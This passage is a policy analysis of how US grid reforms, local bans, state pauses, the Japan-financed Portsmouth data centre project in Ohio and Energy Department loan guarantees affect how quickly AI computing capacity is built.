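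Most of the operators filed their proposals in mid-November. The most ambitious came from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres. It wants to study new power plants and large customers together in one year (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A screening stage and a single full study would replace three full studies. PJM claimed in its filing that this should be "twice as fast as the current process" (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026).

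But PJM doesn't expect to take the first applications until late November 2027. If the first study lasts the planned 12 months, it will finish around the end of 2028, three years after the energy secretary's request. Developers may then have to wait for new lines and substations. The reform may eventually save time, but it can't have added any compute by late 2026.

PJM's other proposal could help sooner. At present, a large data centre that wants full service would probably have to wait until the utility has finished all the necessary upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. PJM would offer three new services that let a customer connect earlier if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. OpenAI asked for something very similar in 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the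 customer must be able to cut its use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after another. PJM wants to start offering the services in March 2027.

In the example above, a site that could connect in month 18 by accepting occasional power cuts would open 18 months early. How much computing it gained would depend on how often PJM cut its power. PJM's last two auctions secured less generating capacity than it wanted, so the cuts might not be rare.

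Other regions have proposed different terms. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, already has an interruptible service that customers can use for up to seven years while waiting for a permanent connection. It has also proposed a service that would cut a customer off completely whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. That is well below the limits proposed in several other regions, so a data centre on this service might often be idle. New England's grid operator would require large customers to bring new power supply if they want guaranteed service.

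FERC's legal powers are also limited. On 9 October 2026, it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan under which new large customers without matching generation would lose power first. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the commission thought this intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. PJM could keep a register of large customers, but the states would decide whom to cut off first in an emergency, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

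The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect FERC's approach to fail. They argue, in work summarised in Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026), that the grid operators are not impartial and developed when demand hardly grew. The operators then let the queue of proposed renewable plants grow larger than the country's existing stock of power plants. Makholm and Olive expect data centres to keep finding ways around the grid. If they are right, state air permits will matter more and faster interconnection studies less.

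### Local bans and the Ohio petition

About 15 Ohio communities had halted future data centres by March 2026, according to WVXU's *Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio* (2026). Industry spokesman Dan Diorio said that a moratorium makes a place seem unpredictable to developers. A ban in one town may only move the project to another, but the developer then has to find new land and may need a new grid study, so the country could get the same capacity several months later.

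In November, Ohio voters approved restrictions or bans in 21 local ballots, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The group Conserve Ohio has also proposed a state constitutional amendment that would ban new data centres using more than 25 MW, including those in existing buildings, according to Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*. Even the average large project would exceed that limit.

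Conserve Ohio missed the 2026 ballot and is now aiming for 2027, according to News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026). By mid-November it had collected about 150,000 signatures in a little over seven months. High turnout in the governor's race raised the number it needs from about 413,000 to more than 459,000. If the deadline is again 1 July, the group will have to collect signatures at more than twice its previous rate, even if every signature so far is valid.

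The petition may well fail, but a bank can't be sure that a site it finances today will be legal to expand in 2028, and that kind of uncertainty makes lenders cautious. The incoming governor, Amy Acton, also campaigned for a conditional moratorium. Austin Baurichter, one of the petition's organisers, dismissed her proposal as "political doublespeak" because it would leave Ohio open for business.

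### The pause in Texas

Texas had been much more welcoming. By August 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, faced an estimated 474 GW of connection requests (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than nine times the generating capacity the country added in 2024. Many of the projects will never go ahead, since developers often apply in several places before choosing one.

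On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid and paused approvals for the first group, known as Batch Zero. Regulators later planned to audit up to 300 projects, most of them data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT also asked developers about effects on local communities and received answers for 93% of 465 projects.

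The headline of Cobler (2026), *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, overstates the August pause. Abbott had stopped new grid approvals, but developers could still build, and they could open without the grid if they had their own power. On 21 September he blocked much of this by telling the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits too. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes both steps. The regulator handles air pollution and runoff from construction sites, so the September order affected both gas plants and new building work.

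Texas resumed issuing environmental permits for data centres in November, after ERCOT told the governor's office that it had collected the information on communities. SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then, Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on 10 December, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

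A developer whose slowest step is the grid connection could lose more than four months if approvals wait for that report. The two-month halt on environmental permits might not delay that developer, but could delay another that needs an air permit for its turbines. Some grid delay might have happened anyway, because ERCOT had already planned some audits. The audit could also shorten the queue if it removes projects that nobody seriously intends to build. Even so, developers probably lost more time to the Texas pauses in 2026 than they gained from the new wetlands permit and FERC's June orders, because the grid operators' new rules were still proposals.

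### The pledge on electricity bills

Many opponents fear that data centres will raise other people's electricity bills. The White House responded in March 2026 with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Companies that sign it agree that large power users, rather than households or other businesses, will pay for the new power plants and related infrastructure those users need. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that at least seven utilities in PJM's region have signed, including Dominion and Exelon.

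The pledge is voluntary, and it leaves regulators to decide how much of a shared plant or line each data centre should pay for. PJM ran into this problem when it tried to buy 6.8 GW of new generating capacity to cover a shortfall expected in 2028–29. It had planned to start on 30 September but delayed at the last minute after FERC objected to parts of the plan. FERC was concerned that the costs might not fall on the customers who had caused them.

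The Department of Energy cited the pledge when it supported FERC's objection. PJM said it would file a revised plan by 29 October rather than wait for hearings that could last until February. Making data centres pay their share is fair, and may be necessary to keep public support, but here it delayed the purchase of power they will need.

Biden's order would have made similar payments a condition of a lease, which an agency could enforce against the developer. The order applied only to federal sites, whereas a company can sign the pledge wherever it builds. Neither the order nor the pledge would deal with complaints about noise. Most of the resistance in Ohio and Texas came after the pledge, though it might have been stronger if there had been no pledge.

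### Does federal support make the opposition worse?

Residents might oppose a data centre more strongly if they think the federal government is forcing it on them. They might also resent public help for rich companies. A developer with the president's support could add to the opposition by spending less time working with local officials.

There isn't much evidence for this yet. Texans of both parties fought projects over the electricity grid, pollution and water, which would worry people living near a data centre even without federal support. Hinojosa attacked Abbott for his attitude to the industry and won, which suggests that visible support can hurt a politician. But Abbott was a state governor who had already paused approvals, and voters had many other reasons to choose between them.

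To test whether federal backing increases opposition, researchers could compare sites just below and just above the 100 MW threshold in Trump's order, such as those of 90 MW and 110 MW, before and after July 2025. Simply counting protests at federally supported sites would be misleading, because those sites tend to be larger and would attract more opposition anyway. If moratoria and lawsuits increased only at the sites above the threshold after the order, federal backing would be a plausible cause. The test would fail if developers had enlarged their projects to qualify, and it might miss the effect if few residents knew which projects qualified.

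If the Permitting Council's website lists enough data centres, researchers could use it to check whether opposition to a site grew in the months after it was listed. They could compare those sites with similar unlisted ones nearby.

A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could describe the same data centre to two randomly chosen groups of residents and tell only one group that the White House supports it. They would need to report the results by party, because Trump's support might win over some people and put off others. To estimate the delay, they would also need records of council votes, lawsuits and permit dates, since an unpopular project can still open on time.

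## Federal land and foreign state money: the Portsmouth site in Ohio

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites where companies might build AI data centres. It wanted the first data centres running by the end of 2027. In July it picked four sites to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Picking a site only let the department invite proposals from developers.

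The Portsmouth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon in southern Ohio, was on the longer list but wasn't one of the four. Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that it now has a developer, a tenant and a signed lease for what could become the world's largest data centre. The project combines public land, loans from a foreign state, federal help with permits and local tax relief. The site won't provide any computing before 2028, so it will miss the department's original target.

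### How a tariff deal became a loan

In July 2025 Japan agreed to finance up to $550 billion of projects in the United States in return for a 15% tariff on most of its exports. Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US* put the previous rate at 25% and the promised sum at about 12% of Japan's annual economic output. The American government chooses the projects, and the president must approve each one.

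The Commerce Department named the first three projects in February 2026. Together they were worth $36 billion, of which $33 billion was for a 9.2 GW gas plant at Portsmouth that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would operate. The trade magazine POWER noted that neither the government nor the company had explained how they would finance the plant, get permits for it or connect it to the grid, or when it would open.

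A Japanese state-run bank can lend to a project directly, or a state agency can insure loans from private banks, which Mint expects to count towards the $550 billion. Either way, Japanese taxpayers carry much of the risk. Japan has already approved state loans for the Ohio plant and for two other huge gas plants, in Texas and Pennsylvania. "Whatever Donald Trump wants to build, the Japanese will finance it for him," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

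Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said in October that the project involved no public dollars. That may be true of American loans, but the Japanese lenders are public bodies, and the United States offered Japan lower tariffs to get their money. Because Japan makes the loans, American budget officials don't have to record a credit subsidy cost. The cost to the United States is the tariff revenue it gave up, which is hard to assign to one power plant.

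SoftBank presented the full plan in Piketon in March. The plan added 10 GW of data centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SoftBank plans massive US power plant for AI data centers* (2026), and raised the price of the gas plant slightly, to $33.3 billion. It also included $4.2 billion of transmission work with the utility AEP Ohio. No tenant had yet publicly committed to the campus.

### The lease and Nvidia's guarantee

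OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for about 8 GW of computing equipment. The other 2 GW of the planned power supply covers cooling and other overheads. SB Energy will build, own and run the data centres, and OpenAI will pay rent only as each part is finished (OpenAI, 2026).

A developer can't easily borrow for 20 years against a lease to a tenant that loses money, so Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's lease. Its guarantees cover the first 4.25 GW of computing equipment, or about 5 GW of total power, and could cost it up to $105 billion. Nvidia (2026) said in its quarterly filing that the guarantees would take effect in nine phases, as each part of the site opened and its lease began. The amount at risk should then fall over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

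If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy first looks for another tenant or a buyer. If, for example, Nvidia had guaranteed that one phase was worth at least $12 billion and the best new lease was worth $8 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, explained that Nvidia could also take over the lease itself. OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

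The guarantees give lenders strong protection. At Cushman & Wakefield's average of $17.6 million per megawatt for a site without chips, 4.25 GW would cost about $75 billion, well below the cap. The comparison is rough because the guarantees also cover some of OpenAI's power payments. Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* (2026) reports that SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's involvement would help secure investment-grade finance.

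Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion for the whole campus. Its shares fell 5% after the Wall Street Journal reported those talks, and the companies reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia kept an option to support the rest of the campus later.

In return, Nvidia will supply almost all the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 GW could bring the company as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). That potential revenue explains why Nvidia gave OpenAI the kind of backstop that OpenAI's finance chief had once suggested the federal government might provide. The deal also supports the sceptics' claim that the industry can find credit without the federal government, at least while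 Nvidia can afford to provide it.

### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

If OpenAI runs out of money, who bears the loss depends on when it happens. Nvidia's guarantee doesn't apply until a building is finished, so before then SB Energy's shareholders and its construction lenders would be exposed. After the building opens, Nvidia would absorb much of the loss on the first 4.25 GW. It has promised nothing yet for the rest of the campus.

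The gas plants have separate risks. Mint expects the American government, not the companies that build the plants, to own them once they are finished. If OpenAI stopped paying, the government could lose the main customer for several gigawatts of generation and might not earn enough to repay the Japanese loans. OpenAI describes the plants as connected to the grid, which would let the owner sell power to someone else. But Ohio's siting board describes the first plant as supplying the data centre directly, so its power may be harder to sell to others.

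Many of the companies are also so closely tied financially that they would get into trouble together. SoftBank controls SB Energy and is a major backer of OpenAI. OpenAI owns part of SB Energy, its future landlord, and has warrants for more shares worth about $5.5 billion, according to Basil (2026), in *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*. Nvidia is investing in SB Energy, guaranteeing OpenAI's lease and selling it the chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, rejected the criticism that this is circular financing, arguing that AI companies have real customers and too little compute to serve them (Fortune, 2026). That may be a good reason to build, but a fall in demand for AI would still weaken OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia at the same time.

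### Money promised and money in hand

The complete campus could cost as much as $500 billion, according to a New York Times estimate cited in Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. That is in line with $50 billion per gigawatt. Very little of the money is in hand.

| Source of money | Amount | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese-backed finance for gas plants | $33.3bn | Some state loans approved, but no Ohio permit for the first plant |
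| SB Energy and SoftBank, for the grid | At least $4.2bn | Promised, with the main new line awaiting state approval |
| OpenAI and SoftBank shares in SB Energy | $1bn | Invested earlier in 2026 |
| Nvidia shares in SB Energy | $3bn | Committed, at least partly through the planned stock market listing |
| Other investors in the listing | $5–7bn | Not raised |
| Nvidia guarantees | Up to $105bn | Signed, but not in force until leases begin |
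| Loans for the data centres | Not announced | Structure undecided in August |

Jiji Press' *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO* put Nvidia's total investment at $3 billion. SB Energy had hoped to list its shares in September. By October it was considering December or even 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. A delay matters because the listing was meant to raise some of the shareholders' money that lenders want to see before they commit their own.

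SB Energy also reported a backlog of $439 billion, though it took in only $139 million in the first half of 2026. The company calls itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, but it has no operating data centres and can't collect rent from OpenAI until it builds some.

### Can they build it in time?

*A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that energy analysts see more pitfalls than promise in the gas plant. Its size alone is a reason for doubt. It would be nearly seven times as big as the 1.35 GW gas plant that Ohio approved for another data centre in November, which will itself be among the largest in the state. The developer would need turbines when manufacturers already have long queues, and *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) points out that somebody also has to build or expand the pipelines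 to supply the gas.

The developers plan to build in stages. OpenAI says the first 800 MW can open in 2028, powered mostly through existing AEP lines. The first new gas plant would add 1.77 GW, and a second, at an earlier stage of development, would add up to 5 GW. At the project's ratio of power to computing, the existing lines and the first plant could support about 2.2 GW of equipment, roughly half of what Nvidia has guaranteed.

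This answers the worry about scale well, since the first stage doesn't need the later ones, but it is a weaker answer on timing. The developer wants to start building the first gas plant in early 2027 and open part of it about 18 months later, whereas the Institute for Progress thought a gas plant would take about three years even if turbines were available. The schedule isn't impossible, because some units will be simple-cycle turbines, which are quicker to install because they don't reuse exhaust heat to make steam. But the Ohio Power Siting Board won't hold its local hearing until 10 December, and formal evidence comes after that, according to O'Connell in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. Later stages also need a new high-voltage line of about 50 miles, which the same board has to approve.

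The county hasn't agreed to the project either. On 18 November its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In return, the company would pay the county, schools and other local bodies up to $1.5 billion, including $120 million by 2029 whether or not any building was running. Another $300 million would arrive in three parts, as SB Energy closed construction financing for the first, third and fifth of up to 17 buildings.

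Residents questioned the plan for more than three and a half hours the following week. They raised concerns about contamination from the old plant, noise, water and family illness (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*). The county's lawyer told them, "Nothing has been decided." If voters pass the proposed Ohio ban on data centres above 25 MW, any buildings the company hasn't finished would also be at risk.

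### What the government added

The parts of the project furthest along are mostly on private land, even though land is the most obvious form of federal help. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) describes a state application for a site next to the federal one. The first gas plant would also be next to the federal site. A federal permitting website lists two data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, though OpenAI says the whole campus will eventually use federal land as well.

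Federal land had also been available for a long time. A local non-profit has received more than 350 acres of the old plant since 1998 to attract new industry. In *Tiny Piketon Nonprofit Helps Turn Portsmouth Site Toward New Industry*, Ellison quotes its lawyer recalling "years of reaching out to developers" before the interest came. Demand for large sites changed much more in 2026 than the land did.

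The old plant probably left behind a good electricity supply, because enriching uranium took an enormous amount of power. OpenAI is counting on the existing lines for its first 800 MW. But the utility owns those lines, and a developer on neighbouring private land might have been able to use them without the Energy Department's help.

In June, federal officials also accepted Portsmouth into FAST-41, a programme that coordinates permit reviews by different agencies and publishes a timetable. They aim to finish important parts of the review by late December. FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental law, and in the summer Ohio's environmental agency still found a water-quality application incomplete.

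The Japanese loans are the form of help that a private site would most likely have lacked. Private investors are already building gas plants for Ohio data centres, and Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers* counted ten after the November approvals. But all are much smaller than 9.2 GW, and a bank might not finance several gigawatts for one tenant at any reasonable price. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, also thinks White House backing gives these plants credibility that many private projects lack. He warns that cheap government-directed loans could drive out private investment in energy.

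### Brought forward or only moved

At least for the first 800 MW, the government may only have influenced where OpenAI gets its compute. SB Energy was OpenAI's preferred developer for multi-gigawatt campuses by January 2026, a month before the Commerce Department announced the gas plant. The two companies had also just signed a 1.2 GW lease in Texas. Without Portsmouth, they would probably have looked for another large site. Portsmouth would open in 2028, and OpenAI expects several sites with no federal land or Japanese money to open at least as early.

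The case for a real gain is stronger after 2028, when the campus will need power that doesn't yet exist. If the Japanese loans pay for plants that private lenders had refused to fund, and those plants use turbines that manufacturers would not otherwise have made, the loans will increase the country's supply of power for AI. If SB Energy merely takes turbines that another Ohio developer was going to buy, the project will change only where in Ohio the compute is located.

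SB Energy's own records could settle much of this. They might show which other sites it considered in 2025, when each could have had power, and what private banks would have charged to finance the gas plant. If the company rejected a site that could have had power in 2028, that would suggest the help changed only the location. If every alternative had to wait until 2031, the help could have brought forward the capacity that opened early by up to three years.

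Outside researchers could also check some of this. Ohio's siting board handles Portsmouth and the privately financed gas plants under the same rules, so researchers could compare how long each takes to get from application to approval, and then to first power. Fairfield Energy Center, the 1.35 GW plant approved in November, is a useful comparison. If Portsmouth takes just as long to get approved, White House support will have done little to speed up its state permit, although the Japanese loans might still have made the plant possible.

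## Do public loans and guarantees add capacity?

Since October 2025 the Department of Energy has announced about $65 billion of loans for large power plants and transmission lines, many of which will serve data centres. Nearly a third of the money is for projects that won't deliver any power until after 2030. Most of the rest is for companies that had already found customers or planned the work, so the loans have probably added little AI capacity so far.

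### How a guarantee lowers the interest rate

A lender charges interest partly to cover the chance that the borrower won't repay. When the government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, so the lender can charge a rate close to what the government itself pays. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. It pays $944 million a year at 7% and $802 million at 5%, so a guarantee that cut the rate by two points would save it about $142 million a year.

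The guarantee's saving is small compared with what an AI data centre costs. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for 200 MW. On Epoch AI's estimate, owning and running that much computing equipment costs about $1.7 billion a year, or $2.6 billion if the chips last only three years. The guarantee would save 5% to 8% of that yearly cost. If Jensen Huang's high revenue estimate is right, the developer could take in as much by opening a week earlier.

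A careful lender wouldn't make a 20-year loan against chips that may be out of date within five years. On a short loan, most of each payment goes to repaying the amount borrowed, so the interest rate matters less.

| Length of a $10bn loan | What it might finance | Yearly payment at 7% | Yearly payment at 5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Chips | $2,439m | $2,310m | 5% |
| 20 years | Buildings | $944m | $802m | 15% |
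| 30 years | Power plants and lines | $806m | $651m | 19% |

Cheap credit helps power plant projects more than chip purchases, so governments have good reason to lend for power first.

A guarantee would save weaker borrowers more. CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 15% in October 2026. If a guarantee cut the rate on a five-year, $10 billion loan from 15% to 5%, the yearly payment would fall by $673 million, or 23%. But lenders want 15% because they think CoreWeave might default, and a guarantee would pass that risk to the government. The country as a whole gains only if lenders overestimate the risk or the government can reduce it.

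A guarantee can also let a company borrow more. A developer with $2 billion of its own can build a $5 billion data centre if banks will lend 60% of the cost. If banks will lend 80% because of a guarantee, the same developer can build a $10 billion one. That could add much more capacity than a lower interest rate would. It would also expose the government to more risk, because the developer's money would cover losses only up to 20% of the data centre's cost, instead of 40%.

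### How the government budgets for a guarantee

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency that guarantees a $10 billion loan records as spending only the guarantee's estimated cost to the government, called the credit subsidy cost. This is the present value of the payments it expects to make to lenders after defaults, net of the fees and recoveries it expects. Before the agency can issue the guarantee, either Congress must provide this amount or the borrower must pay it as a fee. For a loan with a one-in-ten chance of losing the government $6 billion, the cost would be about $600 million, or a little less after discounting. If the loan later does worse than the agency expected, the Treasury covers the difference without a new vote in Congress.

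This system favours safe borrowers. The July 2025 tax law took back unspent money from the Energy Department's largest loan programme and gave it $1 billion instead, with up to 3% for administration, according to Mondaq's *Title XVII*. The other $970 million would cover the subsidy cost of only about $16 billion of loans as risky as the one above, though the programme can guarantee up to $250 billion. To reach that limit, the department would have to keep the average subsidy cost below 0.4% of the loan amount, unless borrowers paid that cost themselves. A regulated utility fits that budget much more easily than a company renting out chips, because the utility can recover its costs from its customers.

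### The Energy Department's lending office

The Energy Department makes these loans through its Office of Energy Dominance Financing, formerly the Loan Programs Office. Congress created the original programme in 2005 to help new energy technologies that banks considered unproven. A typical loan comes from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender under the Treasury, and the Energy Department guarantees it.

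The office offers 30-year loans for up to 80% of a project's cost, at three-eighths of a percentage point above the Treasury's own borrowing rate, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for US Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. The Treasury's rate has risen to levels last seen nearly two decades ago, partly because data centre companies are borrowing so much, and this makes the office's loans more expensive.

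The Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan 2026–2030* (2026) puts the office's total lending authority at more than $300 billion across four programmes. The $250 billion programme accounts for most of this, and its authority to issue guarantees expires on 30 September 2028. By comparison, the office and its predecessor had issued $126 billion of loans and guarantees in their history.

Congress also changed which projects could qualify. Under President Biden, projects in the largest programme had to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The 2025 law dropped this requirement, as Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History* explains. A project can now qualify by replacing or reusing closed energy infrastructure, increasing the output of operating infrastructure, or helping to keep the electricity supply reliable. This opened the programme to new gas plants, which have usually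 been able to get ordinary loans, as NS Energy's *US DOE approves $5.1bn loan to Alliant Energy for power projects* points out.

The office has also become less willing to take technical risks. Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026) says it is shifting towards loans that lower electricity costs. Julie Kozeracki, the office's acting chief investment officer, said in November that the office was less inclined to fund the first small modular reactors of a new design. The Institute for Progress's strongest argument for public loans was for projects of that kind.

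### Which loans could matter before 2030

The table lists the largest power loans the department has closed or conditionally offered since October 2025. Loans with no single date cover many separate projects. The restart dates are the companies' own targets.

| Loan | Amount and status | What it pays for | Expected power | Could it help before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | $1bn, closed November 2025 | Restart of an 835 MW reactor | 2027 | Yes |
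| Duane Arnold, Iowa | $1.9bn, closed September 2026 | Restart of a 615 MW reactor | Early 2029 | Yes |
| Constellation's other reactors | $5bn, conditional | 1.1 GW of extra output | From 2028 | Partly |
| Southern Company | $26.5bn, closed February 2026 | Gas, nuclear, batteries and lines | No single date | Partly |
| Alliant Energy | $5.1bn, closed October 2026 | Gas plants and storage | No single date | Possibly |
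| AEP Texas | $3.26bn, closed July 2026 | 2,800 miles of lines | No single date | Possibly |
| AEP Transmission | $1.6bn, closed October 2025 | 5,000 miles of lines | No single date | Possibly |
| Wyoming Intertie | $2.8bn, conditional | 106-mile line | 2032 or 2033 | No |
| Ten large reactors | $17.5bn, conditional | Parts that take years to make | Mid-2030s | No |

Constellation, the owner of Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1), announced the plant's restart in September 2024, along with a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. The federal loan came 14 months later, so it can't have caused the decision, though it lowered the cost. Duane Arnold's owner, NextEra, also announced a contract with Google almost a year before it got its $1.9 billion federal loan. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra’s Duane Arnold restart* (2026) calls this the Department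 of Energy's largest loan for a nuclear restart.

The Department of Energy announced on 26 October 2026 that it had offered Constellation a $5 billion loan for uprates, which are changes that let an existing reactor produce more power. *Trump Department of Energy Offers Constellation Energy $5 Billion of Financing*, by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, reports that Amazon had already signed a 20-year agreement on 30 September and Google had announced another on 6 October. Together, the agreements cover about 1,080 MW of the 1,100 MW the loan would support. Twenty years of payments from Amazon and Google ought to satisfy most private lenders, though Constellation may have expected the loan when it negotiated those contracts, and cheaper financing could still bring some of the work forward.

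#### The Southern Company loan

The largest loan, $26.5 billion, went to Southern Company's subsidiaries in Georgia and Alabama. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, a web page for data centre developers, claims that the loan will add more than 16 GW to the grid. This is misleading because the total includes licence renewals, which keep existing nuclear plants open without adding output. In Power Magazine's breakdown, only about 5 GW is new gas generation, and another 6 GW is for nuclear uprates and licence renewals.

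Southern also had its customers before it got the loan. Six days before the department announced it, Southern told investors that it had signed contracts for 10 GW with large users, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that nearly all of those projects were under construction. It planned to invest $81 billion over five years. The department estimates that the loan will eventually save Southern more than $300 million a year in interest. That is equivalent to cutting the interest rate on the full loan by about 1.1 percentage points, and is less than 2% of Southern's average planned investment per year. Southern would probably not have cancelled a plant without that saving.

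Households and other businesses may still have to repay much of the second half of the federal loan if AI companies leave when their contracts end. The loan lasts about 30 years, while Southern's data centre contracts last at least 15. Those contracts require minimum payments, collateral and a fee for leaving early. A permitting bill that Congress had sent to President Trump by 4 December 2026 would require large data centres to pay the full added cost of serving them, but regulators would still have to decide how to divide costs that outlast a contract.

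Greg Beard, who runs the lending office, told reporters that his staff would review every Southern project, including those tied to the largest data centres, to make sure it lowered costs for customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. That is a reasonable test for protecting customers, but a project can pass it even if Southern would have built the same thing on the same date with a bank loan.

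#### Power lines and new reactors

The AEP Texas loan has a better chance of adding computing capacity, because waits for grid connections delay many sites in Texas. The money will pay for nearly 100 transmission projects. Power Magazine's *DOE Closes $3.26 Billion Transmission Loan to AEP Texas* reports that the utility has signed letters of agreement for up to 41 GW of new demand through 2030, and Latitude Media adds that most of it would come from data centres. A letter of agreement is weaker evidence of demand than a signed contract, and many of those sites may never open.

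AEP Texas is a regulated utility, so it could probably have borrowed the money elsewhere. The loan also does not speed up connection studies or transformer deliveries. The department emphasised savings of about $685 million on electricity bills and gave no estimate of time saved.

The purpose officials give for a loan can change faster than the project does. The earlier AEP Transmission loan began under President Biden, as part of nearly $23 billion of conditional guarantees his officials offered to seven utilities in their last days in office, according to Energy Connects' *US Awards $1.6 Billion Loan for AEP Transmission Projects*. When the loan closed, Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, said it would help the United States "win the AI race". Alliant's loan also began under Biden, whose administration offered the company $3 billion in January 2025.

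The $17.5 billion loan for ten reactors is more likely than the other loans to fund something that private lenders would not. It would let utilities and the manufacturer Westinghouse order parts with long delivery times, which could end the standoff between suppliers and customers that the Institute for Progress described. The Department of Energy (2026) claims this could bring the reactors forward by up to three years. But the department would still have to choose five of seven interested utilities, and the plants might open in the mid-2030s, according to S&P Global (2026). The loan was not final in November, when Kozeracki said there could be news in the coming weeks and months.

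The Wyoming line would also come too late. T&D World's *Bridging Regional Grids* reports that the developer expects permitting to take until about 2029 and construction to start in 2030. Cheaper debt can't do much to speed up a project that still needs three years of permitting.

The best evidence that a federal loan made a difference would be the utility's own plans from before it applied. If those plans showed that the utility would have delayed or dropped a plant without the loan, the department could fairly credit the loan with getting the plant built sooner or at all.

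### The argument over a backstop

None of these loans pays for the data centres. Whether the government should guarantee loans for those too became a public argument on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at a Wall Street Journal technology conference. She was discussing how to finance chips when nobody knows how long they will stay useful, and suggested that a government backstop could lower the cost of the debt and let companies borrow more against each dollar of their own money.

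Friar withdrew the remark on LinkedIn that night. She wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. She said she had meant that the government and private companies both had a part in building industrial capacity. But her original description of what a guarantee does was accurate.

David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout the next day, though he didn't think anyone had really been asking for one. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI wanted no guarantees for its data centres and had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories. He said taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions, but he thought governments might build and own computing capacity for themselves, as long as they kept the gains.

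Altman's distinction between data centres and chip factories makes economic sense. If the government guarantees a loan for a data centre while chips are scarce, the owner may get chips that another company would have used. A new factory can increase the total supply of chips, but it takes years to build, so a guarantee issued in late 2025 would have done little for AI capacity before the end of the decade.

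The distinction is less useful for deciding who benefits, because OpenAI would gain from cheaper and more plentiful chips even if the guarantee went to a manufacturer. Altman ruled out only guarantees, not the tax credit for data centres that OpenAI had requested in October.

### What a 35% tax credit would do

The existing credit is for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set it at 25% of the investment, and the July 2025 law raised it to 35% for factories and equipment that enter service after 2025. Construction has to begin by the end of 2026. A company that owes little tax can take the credit as cash, so a version extended to data centres would be valuable to builders that are losing money.

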